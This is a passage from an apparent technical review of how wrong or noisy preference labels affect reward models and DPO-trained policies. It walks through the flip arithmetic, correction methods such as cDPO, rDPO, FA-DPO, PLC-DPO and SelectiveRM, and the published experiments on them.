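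| Policy | Before DPO | After single-turn labels | After double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The policies scored 4 to 6 points higher with double-turn labels than with single-turn labels, which barely helped two of the three policies. This is good evidence that an annotator can't easily tell a useful clarifying question from a useless one without seeing what follows. The experiment doesn't show how often annotators wrongly prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question, because every candidate was a clarifying question. It also measured only the policies and didn't involve training a new reward model.

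The advantage was larger on unambiguous questions (about 7 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5), so resolving ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the question is clear. Another possibility is that the simulated users revealed too much about the answer, since GPT-4 played them and knew the answer each one wanted. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can strongly hint at the answer without containing it.

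Zhang and colleagues also trained policies that could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly. After training on double-turn labels, they asked 56% to 61% of the time and scored between 24 and 29, better than policies that always answered directly but worse than those that always asked. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't cover replies that answer several readings at once. For the Georgia question, it would therefore leave out the reply that gives both capitals, which is probably the best one.

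### Check questions with flaws of their own

Instead of asking for an overall verdict, some systems break an answer into small claims and have the annotator check each one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, did this for models that answer questions about images. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions. The system then turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, so that "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The annotator sees the image and gives one probability for "yes" and another for "no". A claim counts as rejected if "no" is more likely. With n_rej standing for the number of rejected claims, the answer's score is:

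S = −n_rej

The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one, and tied answers don't form a pair.

People agreed with 96.7% of the claim-based labels, meaning that they considered the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one. They agreed with 66.7% of the labels when the annotator gave each answer a single overall score. Yu and colleagues then used DPO to train a policy on each set of labels. The policy trained on the claim-based labels mentioned objects that weren't in the image in 21% of its responses, compared with 53% for the policy trained on the overall scores.

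Yu and colleagues also sampled both answers from the same model with the same settings, so the answers had similar wording and structure and the annotator had less opportunity to judge by style. In another experiment, they replaced the chosen answers with ones that people had corrected. The replacements were more accurate, but the share of the policy's responses with invented objects rose from 10% to 26%. They suspect that the differences in style gave the policy shallow patterns to learn.

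However, a check question can itself be flawed. For example, a photo might show a church clock at 11:20 and a shop clock at 4:00. One answer gives both times correctly, while the other gives 11:20 for both clocks. If the system drops the words "church" and "shop" when it writes the check questions, the correct answer produces "Does the clock read around 11:20?" and "Does the clock read around 4:00?", while the incorrect answer produces the 11:20 question twice. An annotator that looks only at the church clock will reject one claim from the correct answer and none from the incorrect one. The correct answer then scores −1 and the incorrect answer scores 0, so the incorrect answer is labelled as chosen.

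A check question can also repeat a false premise from the answer it checks. If someone applied the method to text, the claim that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs would become "Are tiger eggs larger than chicken eggs?" An annotator that compares the animals' sizes might well say yes. When it checks the other answer, it might also accept the claim that tigers don't lay eggs. Both answers would then tie at 0, so the system would lose a useful pair but avoid a wrong label. If the annotator rejected the correction, the system would label the false answer as the better one.

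The scoring rule favours answers that make few factual claims. "Which clock do you mean?" and "I can't help with that" make none, so both score 0, the highest possible score. A refusal could therefore outscore a detailed correction if the annotator wrongly rejected one of the correction's claims. This is the opposite of the bias against doubt in EMBER. Yu and colleagues drop pairs in which the chosen answer is too short, which should remove many such cases.

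The 96.7% agreement is for finished pairs on image tasks, so it doesn't show how many check questions were flawed or how the method would perform on flawed prompts. The annotator's probabilities could help find some of the flawed questions. Currently, a claim with a 51% chance of "no" counts as much against an answer as one with a 99% chance. A dataset builder could leave out claims where the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close, although this wouldn't help with the clock example if the annotator was sure which clock the question meant.

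## What do bad labels do to the reward model's training objective?

A preference pair carries no sign of whether its label is right, so training treats correct and wrong labels the same way. For each pair it computes a loss from the reward margin m:

loss(m) = −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model

The loss is near zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the chosen answer's relative score falls. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, so the effect of a wrong label depends on the other labels for similar pairs, especially on whether the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones.

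### Random flips shrink the margin

Even careful judges rarely agree completely, so suppose they prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if each judge adds a personal bias to each answer's true reward before comparing the two, and the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution.

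Now suppose that some accident swaps a share e of the labels, regardless of what the pair contains. A label favours A if the judge preferred A and nothing swapped the label, or if the judge preferred B and something did. Adding the two chances gives the observed preference:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed preference is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74.

Suppose 100 such pairs have 74 labels for A and 26 for B. Each label pulls on the margin with a force equal to the slope of the loss, which is one minus the probability the model currently gives that label. If the model starts with the right margin for p = 0.9, it gives A a 90% chance. The 74 labels for A then pull the margin up with a force of 0.1 each, or 7.4 in total, while the 26 labels for B pull it down with 0.9 each, or 23.4 in total. The margin falls until the model gives A a 74% chance, where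 the forces balance because 74 × 0.26 = 26 × 0.74.

The ideal margin, meaning the one with the lowest average loss, is therefore the logarithm of the observed odds, ln(q / (1 − q)). It is 2.20 for the careful judges' preference of 0.9 and 1.05 for the observed 0.74. The flips have cut the margin by about half, but A still scores higher than B. Rearranging the formula shows why:

q − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

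As long as e is below 0.5, the observed preference stays on the same side of 50% as the true one.

Sun and Shen argue that for some purposes, such as sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to the margins between scores, because it usually subtracts a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. Halving every margin has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so the policy learns less from the reward model.

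A developer could lower the penalty to compensate, but random flips don't shrink all margins equally. At a flip rate of 20%, the observed preference can't exceed 0.8, even for a pair on which all careful judges agree. This caps the ideal margin at 1.39, so a clear win and an overwhelming one end up with similar margins.

Weaker preferences also take more data to learn. If each label is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three labels picks the better answer 97% of the time. If each label is right 74% of the time, it takes thirteen labels to do as well. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the extra evidence has to come from similar pairs.

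Random label flips move every pair closer to an even split, which weakens theoretical guarantees that depend on clear preferences. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on regret, the true reward lost by picking the answer that the learned model ranks first instead of the best one. With no assumption about how clear the preferences are, the bound shrinks with the cube root of the reward model's squared error. If near-even preferences are rare, it shrinks faster, and in the extreme case it shrinks in proportion to the squared error. Reducing the squared error by a factor of 1,000 would then reduce the bound by a factor of about 1,000 instead of 10.

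### Clustered flips can reverse the order

An annotator that misses false premises doesn't make its mistakes at random. Suppose careful judges favour the answer that corrects the premise 80% of the time, and the annotator flips 70% of such labels. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The observed preference for the correction is then:

0.7 + (1 − 1.4) × 0.8 = 0.38

The ideal margin falls from 1.39 to −0.49, so the reward model learns to give the higher score to the answer that accepts the false premise. More data of the same kind would only bring the learned margin closer to −0.49.

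The average flip rate can hide the problem. If these pairs make up 5% of the data and the rest have a flip rate of 10%, the average is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 10% = 13%. Someone who knew only the average would expect an observed preference of 0.72 for the correction and a margin of 0.95. That margin is too small but has the right sign.

An ordinary validation test wouldn't reveal the reversal if its labels came from the same annotator. On the false-premise pairs, a reward model that scores corrections higher matches 38% of the labels, while one that scores the false answers higher matches 62%. Since these pairs are 5% of the data, learning the wrong order raises the overall validation score by 1.2 percentage points, and a developer who keeps the model with the best score would choose the one that favors false answers.

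The theory behind reward modelling usually assumes that wrong labels are not in the majority for any type of question. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator is right at least half the time on any pair, and more often when the true rewards are further apart. Annotators can still make many mistakes. In one worked example where both answers come from the same model, about a third of the labels are wrong. But a reward model that matches such labels closely enough will also mostly match the true order. That conclusion no longer holds when most labels for a whole type of question are wrong.

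Pan and colleagues split the expected loss in a way that makes the condition easy to see. They write ρ(x) for the chance that the label on a particular prompt and answer is wrong:

expected loss = average over x of [(1 − ρ(x)) × loss on the true label + ρ(x) × loss on wrong labels]

Because ρ depends on x, the wrong label can have more weight than the true one in a small part of the data, even when the true label has more weight in most of it.

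Whether a reward model learns the reversal also depends on whether it can distinguish the affected pairs from the rest. Suppose it treats all accurate answers alike, and careful judges favour accuracy 80% of the time in the rest of the data too. The false-premise pairs then lower the overall preference for accuracy only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72, and the model still prefers corrections. If the model can recognise false-premise questions as a separate type, it can learn the reversal for those questions alone. A more capable reward model may therefore reproduce this kind of error more closely than a less capable one.

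### Arbitrary labels teach the annotator's habits

When neither answer is better, p is 0.5, and random flips change nothing because the formula gives 0.5 for any flip rate. The ideal margin is zero, as it should be. With little data, the model may still memorise some labels, but these don't favour any kind of answer.

Ties do more harm when the annotator breaks them in a consistent way. Suppose it picks the longer of two equally poor answers 70% of the time. The ideal margin is then ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 in favour of the longer answer, although the quality difference is zero. If that bonus carried over in full to other questions, a longer answer would score higher than a better, shorter one whose true advantage was less than 0.85.

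The length bonus normally won't carry over in full, because the other pairs also affect what the model learns about length. If ties are 10% of the data and length makes no difference in the rest, the longer answer wins 52% of the time overall. A model that applied the same length bonus everywhere would learn a bonus of about 0.08. A model that can recognise unanswerable questions could keep the full bonus for those and learn none for the others.

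The simplest remedy is to let the annotator report a tie. A developer can then give the pair a target of 50%, for which the ideal margin is zero. Luo and colleagues also mention two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, that treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. These methods need an annotator that reports ties, which AI annotators rarely do.

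When a question is underspecified, a single score can't represent groups of users who want different answers. If 60% of users who ask about the capital of Georgia mean the US state, the labels might favour Atlanta 60% of the time, for a margin of 0.41. That margin reflects the users fairly, so there is nothing for a flip correction to repair. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores could at least record the disagreement.

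### Corrections that use one flip rate

Several methods change the loss to allow for wrong labels. Researchers developed many of them for DPO, which computes the margin from the policy itself. The margin measures how much more strongly the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the starting model does. The same formulas work for an ordinary reward model, but most published results are for policies.

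Label smoothing replaces the claim that the chosen answer is better with the claim that it is better with probability 1 − e:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) × loss(m) + e × loss(−m)

The developer picks one value of e for all pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the DPO version, cDPO, and shows that it reduces the pull of every label by e. With e = 0.2, a label stops raising the margin once the model gives the chosen answer an 80% chance. This keeps the model from becoming very confident about a label that may be wrong.

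However, smoothing doesn't undo the flips. It has the same effect on the ideal margin as flipping another share e of the labels. In the example with random flips, the preference of 0.74 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.64, and the margin drops from 1.05 to 0.59. Smoothing helps by making the model less likely to memorise individual errors.

If the flip rate is known, it is possible to solve for the true preference. Reversing the formula for random flips gives p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e), and (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 is 0.9. The method that Xu and colleagues call rDPO builds this into the loss:

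corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(m) − e × loss(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

The subtraction cancels the contribution of the flipped labels on average, so the ideal margin returns to 2.20. But the result depends heavily on the assumed flip rate. If the developer assumes 25% instead of 20%, the estimated preference becomes 0.98 and the margin 3.89. At 26% or more, no finite margin fits the data.

The table applies both methods to the three examples. It uses the average flip rate for the random flips (20%) and the clustered flips (13%), and also uses 13% for the ties.

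| Ideal margin | Random flips | False-premise cluster | Ties broken by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judges' labels | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Observed labels, no correction | 1.05 | −0.49 | 0.85 |
| Label smoothing at the average rate | 0.59 | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| Known-rate correction at the average rate | 2.20 | −0.67 | 1.21 |
| Correction at the right rate for each type of pair | 2.20 | 1.39 | No rate works |

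Correcting at the average flip rate makes the reversal in the false-premise cluster worse, because the formula treats part of the 38% support for the right answer as random flips and removes it. The correction increases the length bonus in the same way. No flip rate can correct the ties, because random flips would have left their labels evenly split.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

The last row of the table shows the appeal of a separate flip rate for each pair. Xu and colleagues propose a method for estimating these rates, called FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO). It puts the flip formula inside the loss, where p is now the policy's current estimate, σ(m), and e varies from pair to pair:

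FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

If e is zero, this is the ordinary loss. At e = 0.2, a label that the policy gives only a 10% chance produces a gradient of 0.21 instead of 0.9, so a label that is probably wrong has less effect on training. At e = 0.5 the label has no effect. Above 0.5 the gradient reverses, which is the right correction for the false-premise cluster.

A small logistic regression estimates e from the lengths of the two answers, the probabilities the policy assigns to them, and the rewards the policy implies. The method first trains the policy briefly in the ordinary way, since neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. It then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy.

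The flip model's features all stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so it can learn that errors are common when the answers differ a lot in length, but not that they are common when the shorter answer is better. An annotator that prefers long answers makes errors in the latter case. The features also don't directly describe whether the question has an answer.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on two datasets: UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data with higher-quality preferred answers. For the tests with added flips, they first removed the UltraFeedback pairs with nearly equal scores. They then used a randomly initialised logistic model on the same three kinds of feature to give every pair a flip probability, and swapped the answers in pairs above a threshold. They adjusted this model so that 10% to 40% of the pairs were flipped.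 To make the task harder, they restricted FA-DPO's own flip model to the length features.

The table shows how often each policy's implied rewards ranked the answers correctly on UltraFeedback test pairs without added flips.

| Policy | Pairs flipped | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 78.8% |
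| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 71.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy when the flip rate doubled. AI judges also compared the policies' answers with those of the model before preference training. With 40% of labels flipped, the Llama policy trained with FA-DPO won 68.5% of these comparisons, while the one trained with DPO won 56.1%. The gain was smaller for Pythia, where FA-DPO won 69.8% and the best other method won 67.3%.

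These results are strong, but the type of error tested suits the method. The researchers generated the flips with a logistic model, and FA-DPO estimates them with a logistic model that shares some of its features. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. An AI annotator's errors on false premises depend on what the annotator believes, which may be hard to infer from answer lengths.

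### Treating each label as clean, flipped or tied

FA-DPO can ignore a pair whose flip rate it estimates at 50%, but it has no separate category for ties. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds one through posterior label correction, which gives each pair separate weights for the label being correct, the label being reversed, and neither answer being clearly better.

The method computes the weights from the policy's current margin on the pair. It standardises this margin to a value z by subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their standard deviation. It treats a high z as evidence that the label is right and a low z as evidence of a flip, and it gives a tie more weight when z is near zero. With equal starting weights and the paper's default settings, a pair at z = −1 would get a weight of about 91% for a flip, 6% for a tie and 2% for a correct label.

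PLC-DPO takes a weighted sum of three losses, one for each possibility. The ordinary loss favours the recorded label, the reversed loss favours the opposite label, and the tie loss pushes the margin towards zero. PLC-DPO uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training, and afterwards stays close to it on any pair for which no weight clearly dominates.

In the main comparison, Cho and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to four datasets, and used a Skywork reward model to compare their answers with those of DPO policies trained on the same data. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of the comparisons on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method. (The paper also calls that method rDPO, but the source it cites for it is about separating length from quality.) Nearly all the gain came from UltraFeedback and HH Golden. On the other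 two datasets, PLC-DPO did about as well as DPO.

PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO grew when the researchers damaged the labels. They flipped 30% of the labels at random in the two datasets where PLC-DPO had shown no advantage, and it then won 72% and 70% of the comparisons with DPO. An older method called ROPO won 69% on both. In another test, they replaced some of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs of answers that had equal scores, and put the two answers in random order. As the share of these ties rose from zero to 30%, PLC-DPO's win rate rose from 58% to 69%. This is encouraging for questions where no answer is better, although an annotator that breaks ties by length doesn't choose at random.

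The win rates make the weights look more reliable than they are. Cho and colleagues applied the method to pairs that several people had labelled. The average tie weight was 0.08 when the people agreed and 0.10 when most of them called a tie. The difference is in the right direction, but even for clear ties the method mostly treated one answer as better.

The method's ability to find flipped labels varied a lot. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the average flip weight was 0.47 for the flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. The method did much worse in a separate test that flipped what the paper calls hard pairs. With 5% of the labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.07 for the flipped pairs and 0.28 for the rest, so the method rated the wrong labels as more reliable than the others. In this test, the flip weights ranked flipped pairs above the rest better than chance only when the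 flip rate reached 30%. Some of the untouched labels were probably wrong to begin with, but that can't explain why the known errors got such low flip weights.

### Leaving out labels that disagree with their neighbours

SelectiveRM, by Pan and colleagues, works with labels on single answers instead of pairs, so it doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula. It leaves out labels that don't fit the model's predictions for similar answers.

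It relies on optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match two collections of items. Here one collection consists of the labelled answers and the other of the reward model's predictions. With z for a numerical representation of a prompt and its answer, the cost of matching label i to prediction j is:

cost = squared distance between z_i and z_j + loss between label i and prediction j

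A match is good if the two answers are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. Standard optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. SelectiveRM matches only a set share of them, ideally one minus the noise rate, and leaves out the labels with the worst matches. The reward model then trains on the matched labels, and the process repeats.

If an annotator gives good marks to most replies that point out a false premise but a bad mark to one, the bad mark conflicts with the predictions for similar replies, so SelectiveRM will probably drop it. If the annotator gives bad marks to most such replies, the few good marks conflict with the predictions instead.

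The researchers tested the method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. People labelled HelpSteer, while people and a language model labelled PKU-SafeRLHF together. The researchers turned the scores into two classes, flipped some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. A small network predicted each label from an existing reward model's representations. The table gives the mean squared error on the test labels, where lower is better.

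| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM did best on all three datasets, but on UltraFeedback it barely beat the best alternative. Most of the improvement came from leaving labels out. A version that left labels out without comparing the answers' content reached 0.065 on HelpSteer and 0.109 on UltraFeedback.

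Pan and colleagues also trained policies with the resulting reward models and had an AI judge score the safety of their answers. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the scores on three safety benchmarks rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684. This is evidence that a better reward model led to a somewhat safer policy, though it concerns harmful requests rather than flawed questions.

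The method has a mathematical bound on the reward model's error, but the bound covers only the answers whose labels the method keeps. If the method drops most labels on unanswerable questions, the bound does not limit the reward model's error on answers to those questions.

### Can any correction recover a consistent reversal?

The labels alone aren't enough to tell whether an annotator flips more than half of them. In the false-premise example, careful judges favour the correction 80% of the time and the annotator flips 70% of the labels, so the observed preference is 0.38. If careful judges favoured the correction only 20% of the time and the annotator flipped 30% of the labels, the observed preference would be 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2, which is also 0.38. Replacing the careful judges' preference p with 1 − p and the flip rate e with 1 − e never changes the observed preference, so collecting more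 labels from the same annotator can't distinguish the two cases.

A correction needs other grounds for choosing between them. Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO learns the right preferences if its flip rates are correct. They also prove that its flip model converges to the right rates if the preferences are correct, but neither the rates nor the preferences are known when training starts.

Their experiment does show that recovery is sometimes possible. They reversed the label on every pair above a threshold, so some types of pair had only reversed labels, yet FA-DPO largely corrected for them. This worked because the policy learned what a good answer looks like from the remaining pairs, at least 60% of the data, and the same standard applied to the reversed pairs.

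False-premise questions fit this pattern less well. For most ordinary questions, a direct answer is better than one that declines to answer as asked. A policy that learns this from the rest of the data may treat the correct labels on false-premise questions as errors. If the rest of the data mainly teaches it to prefer true statements, it may instead correct the wrong labels. The outcome probably depends on the dataset, and none of these papers tested it.

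PLC-DPO and SelectiveRM could also strengthen the error. Once a policy has learned from the 62% majority to accept false premises, the labels that favour a correction have low margins, so PLC-DPO may reverse them. SelectiveRM may drop them because they disagree with their neighbours. Both papers acknowledge part of the problem. Cho and colleagues warn about systematic errors that the policy shares with its starting model, and Pan and colleagues warn about noise that imitates a genuine pattern.

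In PLC-DPO, the starting model's knowledge doesn't by itself count as evidence against a label, even though many models have learned that tigers don't lay eggs. The method measures the policy's margin relative to the starting model, so every margin is zero when training begins. The knowledge can still influence what the policy learns from the labels.

A small set of trusted labels would be enough to tell whether the flip rate is above half. Suppose careful judges relabel 100 of the false-premise pairs and favour the response that corrects the premise in 80. With the observed preference of 0.38, this gives a flip rate of (0.8 − 0.38) / (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 70%. Allowing for sampling error in the judges' labels, the rate would be between about 66% and 77%, clearly above half. The developer could then reverse the correction for this type of question or replace the labels. The judges would first need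 a way to find these pairs, because a random 100 from the whole dataset would contain only about five of them.

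## How much do wrong labels damage a reward model in experiments?

In most experiments on wrong labels, researchers take a preference dataset, treat its labels as correct, and swap chosen and rejected in a set share of the pairs. They train a reward model on this data and score it on test pairs whose labels they left unchanged. If the formula for random flips holds, margins should shrink steadily as the flip rate rises, but the order of the answers should mostly stay the same until the rate gets close to half.

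### Flipping labels at random

*Aligning to Illusions* ran this experiment on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data, which has 160,800 human-labelled training pairs. It trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), several times at flip rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The average margin on the test pairs fell by half at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

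Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the chosen answer scores higher, held up much better. The table shows DeBERTa's losses, and its last two columns are calculated rather than measured. Guessing gets 50%, and DeBERTa scored about 17 points above that before any labels were flipped. At flip rate e, the ideal margin keeps at most 1 − 2e of its original size, and less when the preference is clear.

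| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Share of the lead over guessing lost | Ideal margin left, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 14% | 60% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26% | 40% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% | 0% |

The paper describes accuracy as almost unchanged. That is fair at 10%, but at 30% the model's accuracy advantage over random guessing has shrunk by a quarter.

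Gemma's halving point, a flip rate of 32.6%, is oddly high. Even the weakest preferences should lose half their ideal margin by a flip rate of 25%, so Gemma's margins were probably not close to ideal in the first place, which seems plausible after a single pass through the data. The 32.6% figure also comes from a curve fitted to five flip rates, with none between 30% and 50%.

The rewards also followed answer length more closely as more labels were flipped. The correlation rose from 0.16 with no flips to 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50% it fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which ignores how far apart the scores are, peaked at 0.39. The paper interprets this as growing reliance on surface features. At a 50% flip rate, though, the labels carry no information about length or anything else, so the reliance on length must come from the starting model or the training process. An annotator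 that picks the longer of two poor answers causes a different problem, because its labels train the model to reward length.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) had already flipped labels in four datasets. One of them, LMSYS, consists of votes by users comparing chat models. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept when they flipped 30% of the labels.

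| Dataset | Labelled by | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | People | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | People and language model | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages understate the damage, because random guessing already gives about 50% accuracy. If a model scores 70% with clean labels, keeping 95% of that means scoring 66.5%. Keeping 78.9%, as Llama2-7B did on HH-RLHF, would mean scoring 55%, which is only slightly better than guessing. *Aligning to Illusions* suggests that larger models may tolerate more flipped labels, since Gemma did better than DeBERTa. But here the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 did worse on the same dataset than a model a twentieth of its size, so that is at best a loose tendency.

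In the UltraFeedback row, the most relevant one for AI-labelled data, reward models kept at least 93% of their accuracy. But GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback's test pairs, so accuracy there means agreement with GPT-4, including any mistakes it makes regularly. The reward models could still learn GPT-4's judgements when 30% of them were reversed, but the experiment can't show how much GPT-4's own mistakes damage a reward model. Shen and colleagues saw the same resilience on RewardBench, a benchmark with its own labels, but the flips in training were still random.

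Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used HelpSteer2, in which people rate how much better one answer is than another on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Their reward model learns from these ratings rather than only from which answer was preferred, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. To add noise, they replaced a share of the labels with random ratings from the same scale.

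Replacing 50% of the labels this way reverses only about 21% of all labels and turns another 7% into ties. This is because, if the original label wasn't a tie, a random step has a three in seven chance of reversing it and a one in seven chance of making it a tie. The second column of the table counts each tie as half a flip.

| Labels replaced | Comparable flip rate | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
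|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

With 50% of the labels replaced, the model lost a quarter of its lead over guessing on RewardBench, a loss similar to DeBERTa's. However, small differences in this table may be chance. The score on RewardBench's reasoning part fell from 0.804 with clean labels to 0.619 with 50% replaced, then rose to 0.724 with 75% replaced.

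### Accuracy, margins and what depends on them

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can hold while margins shrink. If flips reduce a margin from 2 to 0.5, the pair still counts as correct. Shen and colleagues found that flips pushed the model's predicted probabilities towards 50% instead of past it. DeBERTa behaved the same way. As the flip rate rose from zero to 50%, the share of test pairs it got right with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero, but it didn't get more pairs wrong with high confidence.

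Lower confidence can improve a reward model's calibration. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels cut a reward model's calibration error, the gap between its predicted probabilities and how often it was right, from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the unflipped labels had presumably been overconfident.

Accuracy eventually falls because a learned margin also contains some error from limited data, and flipped labels leave more pairs with margins small enough for that error to reverse. An error of 0.3, for example, can reverse a margin of 0.2 but not a margin of 2. Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the overall accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa's verdict changed on 11.3% of the test pairs while its accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which implies that about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these verdicts would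 probably also have changed if the model had been retrained on the original labels with a different random seed.

Whether a smaller margin matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Picking the best of many answers requires only their ranking, which stays the same if flipped labels shrink every score difference by the same factor. But if the part of the score that reflects quality shrinks and the errors don't, the errors have more influence on the ranking.

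Suppose both parts are independent and normally distributed across the answers to a prompt, with s for the spread due to quality and t for the spread due to error. The expected gain from keeping the best of 64 answers, in standard deviations of true quality, is then:

gain = 2.34 × s / √(s² + t²)

Here 2.34 is the expected maximum of 64 draws from a standard normal distribution. If s and t are both 1, the gain is 1.65. If flips halve s and leave t alone, the gain drops by 37%, to 1.05. In the same example, accuracy on random pairs of these answers drops from 75% to about 65%, so its margin over guessing shrinks by 41%. Accuracy can therefore measure this damage quite well, as long as the test answers are as similar to each other as the ones the reward model will choose between.

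*Aligning to Illusions* tested DeBERTa and Gemma reward models trained with different shares of their preference labels flipped. A Gemma model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the answers it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unflipped labels scored those picks. With no flips, the picks scored 0.335 points higher than a random answer. This gain shrank as the flip rate rose and was practically zero at 50%. Because the model trained on unflipped labels was also the judge, its own picks were bound to look best, and the scores measure agreement with that model more than quality.

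The damaged models gave their picks increasingly high scores as the number of answers grew, even at a 50% flip rate. This is unavoidable, since the highest of 64 scores will usually be higher than the highest of two. A developer therefore can't use a reward model's own scores to check whether picking from more answers helps.

In reinforcement learning, smaller margins have less influence relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Some algorithms cancel this effect, at least in the main part of the training signal. One is GRPO, which Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used in their experiments. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and turns their rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer:

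advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO divides reward differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so halving every difference leaves the advantages unchanged. But the division also enlarges differences that are mostly error. If eight answers to an unanswerable question are equally poor and their scores differ only because of chance or length, GRPO will still treat some of them as clearly better than the others.

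In 2024 experiments on summaries and dialogue, Gao and colleagues measured how wrong labels affected the policy itself. They had a large reward model, trained on human preferences, label pairs of answers from a 770-million-parameter model, and treated those labels as correct. They then added errors to the labels, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and used the large reward model to judge how often its answers beat those of the model before this training. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still won more than half of its comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong, but fewer than half when 50% were.

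The steep drop at the end fits the flip formula. Near an even split, going from 10% to 20% wrong labels removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of it. A developer who sees little harm from a small increase in noise could therefore badly underestimate the harm from the next increase if the data is already poor.

Raw margins are also hard to compare between models trained in different ways. Afsharrad and colleagues report that when their seven-step reward model ranked RewardBench pairs wrongly, it did so by an average margin of 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Their model also made fewer mistakes (282 against 433), so it was probably better. But its training includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries between steps close together, which tends to keep the scores small too. Shrinking all of a model's scores by the same factor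 would make its mistakes smaller without changing which answers it prefers. It would be fairer to compare the size of each model's mistakes with the typical size of its own margins.

### Replacing people's labels with Gemini's

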